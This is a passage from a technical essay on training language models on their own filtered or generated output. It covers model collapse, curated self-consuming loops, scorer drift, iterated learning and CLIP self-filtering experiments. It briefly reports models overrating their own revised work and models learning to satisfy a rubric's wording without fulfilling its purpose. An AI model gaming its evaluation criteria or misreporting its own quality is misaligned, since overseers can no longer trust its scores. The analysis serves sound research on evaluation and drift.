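| 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 86% |

Chance omissions alone predicted these figures to within one percentage point. OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations without fresh text. Le suggests that it did better because every generation started from the same pretrained parameters. A successor trained from scratch would not have this advantage.

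Developers can also keep the original data and add synthetic text to it. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Collapse or Thrive* that models collapsed when synthetic text replaced the real data, but stayed stable when synthetic text was added to the real data, even as the proportion of real data approached zero. When each generation trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, performance declined slowly.

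These remedies have limits. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model's generalization from improving. So even when real data prevents a decline over generations, the synthetic data can still do harm.

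Selecting typical text can worsen the loss of rare words. When Le kept the output most likely according to a separate sample of Darwin's writing, 2% of the rare words survived, compared with 20% when Le kept a random half. A scorer that recognizes expertise partly by its usual phrasing could have the same effect. Favoring rare words preserved 56% of them, but the resulting model was worse at predicting human text than the one trained on a random half.

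Riis proves a related result for simple models that choose each word from a short stretch of preceding text. If the models publish text to which they assign high probability, the corpus eventually contains no patterns longer than that stretch. A rule that rewards quality can preserve longer patterns indefinitely if it requires structure that the models' short memory could not produce.

### How selection compounds a small preference

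The central result on selection comes from Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, each round has three steps:

1. The current model generates *K* candidates.
2. A rater picks one of them, choosing candidate *x* with probability proportional to *e*^*r*(*x*), where *r*(*x*) is its reward, or score.
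3. The successor trains on a large number of texts picked in this way.

With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry formula behind the *QuRating* scores. The rater favors better candidates but does not always pick the best.

Let *p*_*t*(*x*) be the probability that the model of round *t* writes text *x*. If *x* is among the candidates, the rater picks it with probability

*e*^*r*(*x*) / (*e*^*r*(*x*) + the sum of *e*^*r* over the other *K* − 1 candidates)

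Each of the *K* candidates could be *x*, so the share of *x* among the picked texts is *p*_*t*(*x*) times *K* times this probability, averaged over possible competitors. When *K* is large, the denominator is close to *K* times the average of *e*^*r* over everything the model writes. Calling that average *Z*_*t*, the two *K*s cancel, which leaves

*p*_(*t*+1)(*x*) = *p*_*t*(*x*) × *e*^*r*(*x*) / *Z*_*t*

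Each round thus multiplies the probability of a text *x* by *e*^(*r*(*x*)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After *t* rounds, *p*_*t*(*x*) is proportional to *p*_0(*x*) × *e*^(*t* × *r*(*x*)).

Suppose a model writes two equally common kinds of text: sound expert prose with a reward of 1.0, and prose that merely sounds impressive, with a reward of 1.2. A rater who sees one of each will pick the impressive one only 55% of the time. But after ten rounds, impressive prose is *e*^(10 × 0.2), or about 7.4, times as common as sound prose.

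| Rounds | Share of impressive-sounding prose |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

The rewards stayed fixed, so the scorer overrated impressive prose by the same amount in every round, but the effect of this constant proxy gap compounded, as it does in Young's reweighting variant. If sound prose had the higher reward, the same arithmetic would bring it to 88%, so the theorem supports the case for the loop as much as the case against it.

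The speed of the shift depends on how the rater chooses. With two candidates at a time, impressive prose reaches about 73% after ten rounds. If the rater instead always took the highest-scoring of four candidates, sound prose would be selected only when all four were sound, so impressive prose would make up 94% of the selection after one round, however small its advantage in reward. Developers who keep only the top-scoring output are closer to this case than to the one in the theorem.

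Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges on the highest-scoring texts that the first model could write, in their original relative proportions. The proof assumes that the reward is fixed, that the first model has some chance of writing those texts, and that each successor reproduces the selected distribution exactly. Under the last assumption, the loop can never produce a text that the first model had no chance of writing. Real models generalize from their training data and make mistakes, so they could write better or worse text than the theorem predicts.

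The result also connects the loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer and penalize it for moving away from its starting point. For large *K*, *t* rounds of selection produce the same model as this method with a penalty of weight 1/*t*, so running more rounds has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, favoring those that a separate classifier labeled confidently. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal over 20 rounds, although the selection rule was not designed to favor any class. A scorer for expertise could similarly come to favor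 the fields that are easiest for it to judge.

### Mixing in real data

If a share *a* of each round's training data is real, the update becomes

*p*_(*t*+1)(*x*) = *a* × *p*_real(*x*) + (1 − *a*) × *p*_*t*(*x*) × *e*^*r*(*x*) / *Z*_*t*

The real data pull the model back in every round. The shift stops growing once this pull balances the effect of selection. If the real data contain equal amounts of sound and impressive prose, the example settles at the following levels:

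| Real data in each round | Long-run share of impressive-sounding prose |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 55% |

Mixing in a small amount of real data thus prevents the scorer's preferred kind of text from taking over completely, but still allows a large shift toward it. The real data would also limit the improvement if the scorer were right to prefer that kind of text. The effect also depends on what the real data contain, so if they were mostly impressive-sounding prose, they would keep the model close to that mixture.

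Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can move from the real data, but only when the share of real data exceeds (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 75% with four candidates. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that above this threshold the model converges to the same distribution from any starting point. Whether the model always converges below the threshold is an open question. As *K* approaches infinity, any positive share of real data is enough for convergence if the highest-scoring texts have some probability from the start and a few technical conditions hold. The table describes this large-*K* case.

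In the image experiment, a mixture with two-thirds real images kept the ten classes roughly equal. The classifier's average confidence still rose before leveling off, so the developers kept some of the gain they were selecting for.

### Raters with different standards

Zhao and colleagues also replace the single rater with many who disagree. For large *K*, the result then depends on the average of *e*^score over the raters, which can differ a good deal from *e* raised to the average score. Suppose every rater gives impressive prose 1.2, while the scores for sound prose follow a bell curve with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of *e*^score for sound prose is *e*^1.5, so it beats impressive prose despite its lower average score, and reaches 95% after ten rounds. Text that divides raters has an advantage because a few enthusiastic raters affect this average more than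 a few hostile ones. That helps expert writing if specialists love it and others do not, but it would help crank theories with devoted followers just as much.

Without real data, the final outcome can depend on an arbitrarily small change in the rewards. If both kinds of prose score 1.1, they stay equally common forever, but if their scores differ by 0.001, the higher-scoring kind eventually makes up all of the output. This matters little for a short loop, since a gap of 0.001 takes 2,000 rounds to have the same effect as a gap of 0.2 has in ten.

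*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies two parties who select a model's output. An "Owner" (the developer) selects output for training, and a "Public" then selects which of the new model's output to share and keep. Each party has a fixed reward, and the original data become a negligible part of the total over time. If the two parties agree on what is best, the model converges on that alone. If their favorites partly overlap, only the overlap survives. If they have no favorites in common, the Public's reward determines which of the Owner's favorites survive.

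The paper's impossibility theorem says that when the two parties' favorites differ, no loop of this kind can do all of the following:

- keep some of the text that only the Owner ranks highest and some that only the Public does;
- give the parties equal influence, so that swapping their rewards would not change the outcome;
- reach the same outcome from every starting model that can write all the possible texts.

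When texts are selected for expertise, the Owner might rank them by correctness and the Public by readability. A loop that met the other two conditions could not guarantee the survival of both a correct but unreadable proof and a readable but mistaken essay.

The Owner's advantage depends on how the paper sets up the loop. In its equations, the next model matches the Owner's selection, while the Public influences it only through the growing dataset. If both selections fully shaped each round's training data, the large-*K* formula would multiply each text's probability by *e*^(*r*_Owner + *r*_Public), and the text with the highest total score would win regardless of who chose first. For example, if the Owner scored sound prose 1.0 and impressive prose 1.2, and the Public scored them 1.3 and 1.0, sound prose would win by 2.3 to 2.2.

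The same researchers found a way to preserve variety without real data. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, have the developers draw one of two fixed reward functions at random for each choice, using the first with probability *q* and the second with probability 1 − *q*. For large *K*, the growth factor is the weighted average

*q* × *e*^*r*_1(*x*) / *Z*_1 + (1 − *q*) × *e*^*r*_2(*x*) / *Z*_2

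where *Z*_1 and *Z*_2 are the averages of *e*^*r*_1 and *e*^*r*_2 over the model's output. A kind of text that becomes rare gets a large boost whenever the reward that favors it comes up, and this can keep it from disappearing. The theorem requires the two rewards to have separate favorites and each to give the other's favorites a much lower score. It also requires that text outside both groups of favorites shrink in every round. When the separation is very large, the first reward's favorites end up with a share close to *q*.

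The need for separation is a serious restriction. If the first reward scores sound prose 0.2 higher than impressive prose and the second does the reverse, the formula above shows that both kinds survive only when *q* is between about 45% and 55%. At *q* = 54%, sound prose already settles at about 90%. If the score differences are 2, both kinds survive for any *q* between about 12% and 88%. If both rewards score impressive prose higher, alternating between them does not protect sound prose. This could easily happen when developers use several language models as scorers, since such models tend to make the same mistakes.

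Falahati and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, with rewards that each favored one class. They measured variety as the entropy of the class proportions, which is 0 for a single class and 2.30 for ten equal ones. Entropy was 0.03 with one reward, 1.10 with two used equally and 1.69 with five, but only 0.04 with two used 30% and 70% of the time. They also trained GPT-2 with two preferred text lengths and found that the lengths stayed more varied when the two targets were further apart. Length is easy to measure, so this experiment doesn't test whether a scorer can recognize quality.

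### Models that train on each other's output

Developers often train on text from other companies' models, either deliberately or because it is on the web. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyzes two models that train on each other's output, each with its own fixed reward. Both models converge if the share of real data is large enough and the training error is smooth and bowl-shaped. But selecting more of one model's data according to its users' preferences can leave that model less aligned with those preferences.

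Extra selection can move a model's output away from what users want, as in a simplified example where one model writes captions and another draws images. The selection directly pushes the captions one unit toward what users want and one unit in a direction they don't care about. The image model responds to both changes, and its images influence the captions. Once the two models settle, the captions are half a unit further from what users want than before the extra selection.

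The example shows that a reversal is possible, but not that a real loop would reach it. With the paper's numbers, the balance point is unstable. A small deviation from it grows by a factor of about 1.6 each time both models retrain, so ordinary retraining would move the models away from it.

Zhang and colleagues trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, selecting warm colors for one and cool colors for the other. They then increased the selected share of the first model's training data from 50% to 60%. This raised the first model's score for warm colors when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but lowered the score in a setting where more of the data did.

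A developer who filtered carefully for correctness could face a similar problem if much of the candidate text came from models trained to please readers. Outsiders could mistake this for drift, even though each developer's standard stays the same.

### Preferences that change with the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, drop the assumption of a fixed reward. They represent each output by a list of features, such as tone or topic, and a preference by a list of weights *w* on those features. The reward is the weighted sum. After each round, the preference moves towards the average features of what the new model produces:

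*w*_(*t*+1) = (1 − *β*) × *w*_*t* + *β* × (average features of the new model's output)

Here *β* is how quickly people get used to what they see. At *β* = 0 the preference never changes, which is the case Ferbach and colleagues studied.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of a model's output is sound prose and 80% is impressive-sounding prose. The scorer's initial preference gives sound prose a weight of 0.6 and impressive-sounding prose 0.4, so it ranks them correctly. Each round uses the large-*K* formula without real data. In one version the preference stays fixed, and in the other it moves a fifth of the way towards the model's output after every round (*β* = 0.2).

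| Rounds | Sound prose, fixed preference | Sound prose, moving preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 27% | 24% |
| 5 | 40% | 17% |
| 10 | 65% | 2% |

When the scorer's preference changes between rounds, the share of sound prose grows for two rounds. By then, the abundance of impressive prose has changed the preference enough that the scorer ranks impressive prose above sound prose, and every later round selects against sound prose. This is drift in the strict sense because the scorer's ranking was right at first and became wrong. A check before the first round would have found no error in the ranking.

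Wei and colleagues prove that without real data, any single output can eventually take over if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and the preference and no other output has the same features. With enough real data, the model and the preference instead converge on the same outcome from any starting point. This proof requires almost all the data to be real. If raters choose as in the example above, less than 0.3% can be synthetic. For the much sharper choices in the paper's own experiments, the limit is less than one part in ten billion. Those experiments stayed stable with 10% synthetic data, so the condition is probably far stricter than necessary, as the researchers suggest.

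The experiments are weaker evidence about drift than about lock-in. When the initial preference was for airplanes, the share of airplanes in the generated images rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats led to cats. But each preference started entirely on one class and moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output per round, or at most 18% in total. A fixed preference for airplanes would have had much the same effect, as it did in an earlier experiment by Ferbach and colleagues.

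Developers can also choose real data to counteract the loop. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output. An even mixture of real data from all ten classes achieved this when it supplied 80% of the training data, but not when it supplied half. A mixture designed to protect those four classes achieved it with only 33%. Developers could likewise add more forum answers by physicians, but only if they knew that their scorer undervalued those answers.

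In this theory, the preferences that change are those of people who see a model's output. In a self-filtering loop, the scorer is a newly trained model, and how closely its standard follows its training text has to be tested by experiment, including in laboratory loops with a model as the judge. The theory also assumes a fixed list of features, so it can describe a scorer that gives less weight to correctness and more to tone, but not a change in what the scorer counts as correct.

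## Why the meaning of expertise may change between rounds

A scorer's standard can change from one round to the next in several ways, but a flawed scorer alone is not enough to cause the change. The next model might copy the standard with errors in a consistent direction, judge pages relative to a pool that has changed, or be trained without the bad examples that taught earlier models to tell good pages from bad. It might also have to rate kinds of text that the original scorer was never checked on. Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from experiments on people and theories of simple learners, with only a few tests on language models.

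### A flawed standard that stays the same

An invented example shows why a proxy gap alone does not produce drift. Suppose that pages vary in true expertise and in expert-sounding style, that the two are independent, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. The first scorer rates each page as

score = 0.6 × expertise + 0.8 × style

This scorer has a strong form of the style bias that the Wikipedia restyling experiment found in real classifiers. With a weight of *a* on expertise and *b* on style, the correlation between score and expertise is

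*a* / √(*a*² + *b*²)

which is 0.6 here. What happens over later rounds depends on how each successor copies the weights:

| Rounds | Exact copying | Each round loses 10% of the expertise weight | Each round loses 10% of the style weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.91 |

If each scorer copies the previous one exactly, it makes the same mistakes every round. Copying errors cause drift only when they affect one quality more than the other. If expertise is harder to learn than style, each successor gives expertise less weight, and the correlation between its scores and actual expertise falls. If style is harder to learn, each successor gives style less weight, and the scorer improves. If both weights shrink equally, the ranking of pages doesn't change.

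The decline in the third column would make the selected pages much less expert. If both qualities follow bell curves, the first scorer's top tenth of pages averages 1.05 standard deviations above the mean in expertise, but after ten rounds the average is 0.44. Developers who compared each scorer only with the one before would probably miss the decline, because the ratings of the first two scorers have a correlation of 0.999.

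Nested filtering can lower the correlation between a scorer's ratings and expertise even if the scorer never changes. Among the top tenth of pages, the correlation for the original scorer is only about 0.29. Pages with little expertise got through only if they had a lot of style, so the filter has already removed the easy cases. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for this kind of problem, in which a fixed judge agrees less with people because the cases have changed.

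### Copying errors that point the same way

Research on iterated learning explains why successive models might all make the same copying error. In iterated learning, each learner forms a hypothesis from data and uses it to produce new data, and the next learner sees only the new data. Linguists developed the idea to explain why human languages share certain features.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analyzed chains of learners who follow Bayes' rule in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. Every learner starts with the same prior, which reflects everything that makes one hypothesis easier to learn than another. The learner updates the prior on the data it receives, then picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner picks a given hypothesis approaches its prior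 probability, whatever data the first learner saw. The prior influences every step, while the original data enter the chain only once.

They illustrate the process with two languages, which could equally be two standards for rating pages. Suppose that a successor to a scorer that rewards correctness has a 10% chance of learning to reward polish instead, while a successor to a scorer that rewards polish has only a 2% chance of switching to correctness. By their formula, the long-run chance of finding the correctness standard is

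0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 17%

A chain that starts with correctness has a 61% chance of using that standard after five rounds and a 40% chance after ten. If a chain starts with polish, its chance of using correctness rises toward the same 17%. If neither kind of switch ever happens, the chain keeps its first standard, as with exact copying in the earlier example.

*Iterated Learning* (Kalish, 2007) confirmed the prediction in an experiment where each person learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. According to a summary in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), participants settled on rising straight lines within one to four generations, whatever relationship the chain began with.

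A filtering loop differs from these chains in ways that could prevent the drift. Its models learn from human documents, which contain information that the previous scorer did not produce. Developers can also reuse the original instructions and expert labels in every round. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that even when each learner learns only from the one before it, suitable training can stop the prior from moving learners away from where they began, although the balance among the surviving hypotheses may still shift.

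The previous scorer still determines which documents its successor is trained on. *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle* (Nasraoui and Shafto, 2016) added this kind of selection to the theory, with recommender systems in mind. In its preliminary analysis, the chain converges on a mixture of the prior and the filter's bias.

The mathematics may also fit language models poorly. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used such chains to study the models' priors in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, but they caution that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. The convergence result requires learners to choose at random among hypotheses, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines whether language models do this or choose deterministically. Griffiths and Kalish found that when learners always choose the most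 probable hypothesis, the outcome also depends on how much information passes between generations.

Guo and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. They measured how systematically sentences with similar meanings used similar grammar. For Llama 2, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31. When the chain began with artificially regular text, the score started at 0.52 and ended at 0.33. Iterated learning predicts similar endpoints from different starting texts, but a general deterioration of the text could also produce them.

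The verbs showed clearer evidence of a consistent bias. Irregular English forms declined by 43%. Rare ones were replaced within three generations, as when "wrung" became "wringed", while "went" mostly survived. Keeping a random 70% of the passages made no significant difference to the grammar score. Keeping the best 70%, as rated by a larger model for clarity and consistency of content, held the score at 0.48 and limited the loss of irregular forms to 15%. However, that rater stayed the same, whereas the proposed loop would replace it every round. The experiment also measured how models write, so it supports the idea of biased copying but doesn't show that a standard for rating documents would change in the same way.

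### A yardstick that moves with the pool

People often judge things against whatever else they have been seeing. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue ones rarer for some students, who began to call purple dots blue. The shift persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to be consistent. Participants' judgments shifted in the same way when they assessed whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

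Successful filtering makes expert text more common, just as blue dots became more common in one version of the experiment. Students in that version became less willing to call a dot blue. If scorers reacted similarly, each would be stricter than the last. With a fixed cut-off, nested filtering would then keep rejecting pages that earlier scorers had rightly accepted. It would still be mathematically guaranteed to stop, but the final corpus could be much smaller than the designers wanted. If developers instead kept a fixed share of pages, a scorer that became stricter about every page by the same amount would select the same pages as before.

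Keeping a fixed share of the data, for example the top tenth, raises the standard for expertise as the pool improves. Pairwise ratings, such as those in *QuRating*, are also relative.

Whether such a shift is a mistake depends on the concept. Levari and colleagues note that a shopper should accept speckled bananas when yellow ones become scarce, but a radiologist should not start finding tumors in healthy patients when tumors become rare. Similarly, the standard for usefulness in training may reasonably shift, because usefulness depends on what else the model will learn from, but the standard for correctness generally should not.

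No one appears to have directly replicated the effect with a language model, and the nearest tests found the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) trained a very small recurrent network, which processes items in sequence, to sort numbers into two categories, and made one category rare halfway through. On a test set where that category was still rare, the network recognized only 61% of the rare category's members but nearly all of the common category's. They explain that models trained to minimize errors tend to favor the majority category.

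*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested large language models by showing them eight example buying decisions before a new one. The more of these examples were purchases for pleasure, the more readily the models treated the new purchase as one. A scorer surrounded by expert text might similarly become more lenient, though the analogy is loose because the examples contained cues to their category and a page in a pool usually has no label.

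Human judgments do not always shift in the same direction either. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, people are usually less willing to call an ambiguous object a target when targets are rare.

The strongest objection to this mechanism is that a scorer can rate each page separately, without seeing the earlier ones. The composition of the pool then affects the ratings only through training. Even information in the prompt may have little effect. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), most of the models used as safety judges kept most of their verdicts when given more context. They were more likely to change their verdicts on text with rare words, so context could affect the ratings of specialist writing more than those of ordinary prose.

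Developers could also give every scorer the same reference pages, ranging from very poor to excellent. Albrecht and Spektor cite a later experiment by Levari that supports this approach. In that experiment, the human effect shrank or disappeared when researchers widened the range of the rare category so that ambiguous items kept their relative position.

### Losing the bad examples

A successor trained only on accepted pages may never see the mistakes its predecessor learned to reject. Young acknowledges this risk for harmful text, noting that if models need to see such text to recognize it, the filter could get worse and the process could stall or drift.

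Young replies that harmful text would stand out to a model trained on clean text because it would look unlike anything in the training data. Discussions of harmful content might also survive the filter even if the content itself did not. When filtering for expertise, looking for unusual text works well for crude failures such as spam, but less well for a confident medical article with a false dosage. That article has the vocabulary and structure of sound articles, so only the dosage looks unusual. A physician's plain-spoken forum answer, however, might look very unusual to a model trained mostly on journal articles.

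Removing bad medical writing from the pretraining data could make the successor more lenient toward errors if it learns from that data what bad writing looks like. The risk is smaller if developers keep rejected pages as labeled examples of what to avoid, as *MiniCPM4* did when retraining its classifier. Textbooks that explain common mistakes could also help the successor tell good medical writing from bad.

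Keeping rejected pages does not correct mistaken rejections. Nasraoui and Shafto point out that a system that gets data only on the items it predicts to be relevant can detect items it wrongly accepted, but not items it wrongly rejected. If the physician's answers go into the set of bad examples, the next scorer learns to reject similar ones more confidently. To find these mistakes, experts would have to review some of the rejected pages. Nasraoui and Shafto also discuss active learning, in which people label the items that are hardest for the model to classify. This would help with borderline pages but would miss those that the scorer rejects with confidence.

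### Text that nobody checked

Developers usually check a scorer on a sample of existing pages, but in the generate-and-select design, later models can write text unlike anything in that sample. In the two-feature example, adding one unit of style would raise a page's score by 0.8 points, while adding one unit of expertise would raise it by 0.6. If style is also easier to change, selection could produce pages more polished than any human page in the original check. The correlation of 0.6 was measured on the original pages and might not hold for these new ones.

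*Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found that language models, including GPT-4, increasingly overrated their own work when they repeatedly revised it using their own feedback. Over ten rounds, their estimates of how much the work had improved rose much faster than its actual quality. The revisions involved no retraining, so a scorer can become less reliable on new text even when its parameters stay the same. If a later model learned its standard of expertise from the overrated text, the meaning of "expertise" would drift.

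*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes how a written criterion can change meaning during training even though its wording stays fixed. The model's answers may change so much that the criterion has to be used to draw new distinctions, or the model may learn to satisfy the wording without fulfilling its purpose. If training also updates the judge, the judge may apply the same words differently. The survey's example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model with feedback based on written principles, where too much training produced boilerplate and overly harsh answers. The survey presents this account as a synthesis of earlier work that still needs experimental testing.

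This mechanism is weaker when developers only filter existing human documents, because repeated selection cannot create new kinds of documents. It can still make unusual combinations of traits more common, such as long, polished articles with almost no evidence. For generated text, the obvious remedy is to have experts check a fresh sample from every round, but developers can then run only as many rounds as experts have time to review.

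### Telling learning from drift

A later scorer should sometimes disagree with an earlier one. For much of the 20th century, physicians commonly blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren presented evidence that a bacterium causes most of them. A scorer that learned this would give lower ratings to many confident textbook passages that an earlier scorer had rated as expert. If the intended meaning of expertise is based on correctness, this change would bring the scorer's working definition closer to it.

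Measuring the amount of change cannot show whether it is an improvement. The survey on rubric-guided learning proposes measuring drift on a fixed set of answers as

1 − correlation between the current scores and the first round's scores

In the two-feature example, the scorer that loses its weight on expertise gets a value of 0.07 after ten rounds, while the one that loses its weight on style gets 0.12. The second scorer improved, but it would look as if it had drifted further. The survey suggests also comparing the scores with human annotations or a fixed, capable judge, which would help distinguish the two cases.

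People also change their standards as they work. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine experienced developers grade the output of language models and saw what they call criteria drift. Some participants added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and some reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required a model to extract only proper nouns from text, but after seeing its answers, they wanted to accept ones that were mostly proper nouns.

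Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade output but can discover those criteria only by grading. They doubt that people would settle on fixed criteria given more time, because the criteria adapted to the model's output. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar behavior in experts, lay users and language models. It raises the question of how much of this is a real change in standards and how much is a reaction to the particular examples shown.

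The most direct way to assess such a change is to have specialists with no part in the loop read pages on which the old and new scorers disagree, without knowing which scorer rated each page higher. If the specialists agreed with the new scorer on 70 pages out of 100, it would probably have improved by their standard. But this test can make learning look like drift when the specialists are wrong, as many would have been about ulcers in the early 1980s.

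Judging a standard by its predictive success depends less on current opinion. A better standard should more reliably identify proofs that pass a proof checker, findings other laboratories can reproduce, and treatments that work. In the ulcer case, trials showing that antibiotics reduced recurrence would count in favor of the new scorer. This test is best suited to correctness and helps little with authorship.

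A single measure of success can also mislead. *RecurSE* (2026) describes a judge trained on its own evaluations. The judge's verdicts on individual rules agreed more and more with human annotations, but after about 130 training steps it became worse at checking whole evaluations. Developers who looked only at the rule verdicts would have chosen a later version that was worse at checking whole evaluations.

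When a disagreement is about what the designers meant, what matters is whether they would endorse the change after thinking it over. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a study of a grading tool, one participant had a criterion for blood loss and added the patient's age after noticing that the same loss is more serious in a child. This change is easy to endorse because the reason for it concerns patients and would hold whatever the tool had produced.

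The proper-noun case is harder to judge. The developers may have realized that their original rule was needlessly strict, or they may have relaxed it to match what the model could do. Their approval of the change is weak evidence for it if they have spent months reading pages that the loop selected, since those pages may have changed their expectations. They could write down the purpose of each criterion in advance and ask colleagues who have not seen the selected pages to judge proposed changes.

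The designers can decide whether "expertise" should include attention to a patient's age, but their approval is not evidence about what causes ulcers. Once they have chosen a meaning, expert judgment and predictive success can show whether a new scorer fits it better than the old one. If they mean usefulness as training data, the relevant test is to train a model on each scorer's selection and compare the models.

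### Fields without checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer with a proof checker or by running the code, and these tests stay the same when the scorer is replaced. A legal argument or an interpretation of a novel has no equivalent test. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that a self-improvement loop can get no better than the signal that replaces human judgment. In law and literary interpretation, that signal is usually itself a judgment by a person or a model.

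*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) shows how uneven the available checks can be. It describes ten sets of evaluation tasks, nine for reviewing legal and commercial documents and one for assessing code quality. Only the code tasks produced numerical scores that the developers could continuously compare with human scores. This was partly because of how they had set up the tasks, so they could presumably have collected numerical human scores for the legal documents too, though that would have taken experts' time.

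Asking several models is no substitute for human judgment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a chain of model judges can come to agree with one another while moving away from human judgment. For example, they might all start to score fluent answers above accurate ones.

Suppose a new scorer starts to rate essays on *Hamlet* that apply a theoretical framework above essays that follow the text closely. Some critics would call this progress and others a fashion, and no later event would prove either group right. Developers could still ask critics from several schools to compare the essays, and then decide which approaches the corpus should include. If they instead kept whichever essays the scorer rated highest and trained each successor on them, the close readings could disappear without anyone having judged them inexpert.

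## Experiments that repeat the filtering

The closest test of repeated self-filtering uses captioned images, though whether a caption fits a photograph is easier to judge than whether an essay on *Hamlet* is expert. Each round of filtering produced a better model than the last, but training one model for longer on the whole pool worked better still. Two projects with language models tried parts of this process. One ran two rounds of selection, and the other made a single pass with fixed judges.

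### Four rounds with CLIP

A CLIP model has one part that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a text. Training adjusts both parts so that an image and its own caption get similar lists, while unrelated images and captions get dissimilar ones. If *u* is the image's list and *v* the caption's, their similarity score is

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

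Here *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |*u*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *u*. An image with the list (3, 4) and a caption with the list (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. If the caption's list were (4, −3), the score would be 0. Real lists are much longer, and good pairs usually score lower. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Madappally Jose and colleagues, 2023) illustrates CLIP filtering with a cut-off of 0.3.

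Developers usually filter image collections with an already trained model, such as OpenAI's original CLIP. This makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the selection and how much from the data that trained the filter. The filter's weaknesses also affect what it selects. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, performs poorly on subjects that became prominent after its training, such as Covid-19.

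In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues filtered a dataset using only models trained on it. They collected 11.49 million image–caption pairs from the smallest pool of DataComp, a benchmark for comparing filters. They trained a CLIP model on 12.8 million samples, slightly more than one pass through the pool, and used it to score every pair. They then trained a new model from scratch on the top 30%, again for 12.8 million samples, and used it to score the whole pool for the next round. This full re-scoring does not test the nested filtering that Young proposes.

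| Model | Training data | Average score on 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Whole pool | 13.5 ± 0.3 |
| Round 2 | Top 30% according to round 1 | 14.6 ± 0.4 |
| Round 3 | Top 30% according to round 2 | 15.4 ± 0.3 |
| Round 4 | Top 30% according to round 3 | 15.6 ± 0.3 |
| Comparison | Top 30% according to OpenAI's CLIP | 15.8 ± 0.2 |
| Longer training | Whole pool, four times as many samples | 18.4 ± 0.9 |

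The ± figures are one standard deviation across three runs with different random starting points. The first two gains are well outside this variation, but the last gain, 0.2 points, is not. By the last round, the selection was almost as useful as the one made by OpenAI's much larger model. Four rounds are too few to show whether progress had stopped.

The model in the last row received as much training as the four rounds combined and did far better than any of them. Each new round trained a model from random parameters, so it had to relearn what the previous model had learned, which Nicolicioiu and colleagues consider wasteful. The comparison is a weaker objection to the loop if a developer already plans to train each generation from scratch, because the loop then adds only the scoring.

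### Oversampling instead of discarding

To avoid this waste, the researchers kept training a single model and changed its data as it learned:

1. Train the model on the whole pool for 12.8 million samples.
2. Score every pair in the pool with the current model and pick the top 30% or 40%.
3. Add a second copy of the chosen pairs to the whole pool, and draw the next training data at random from the result.
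4. Continue training the same model and return to step 2.

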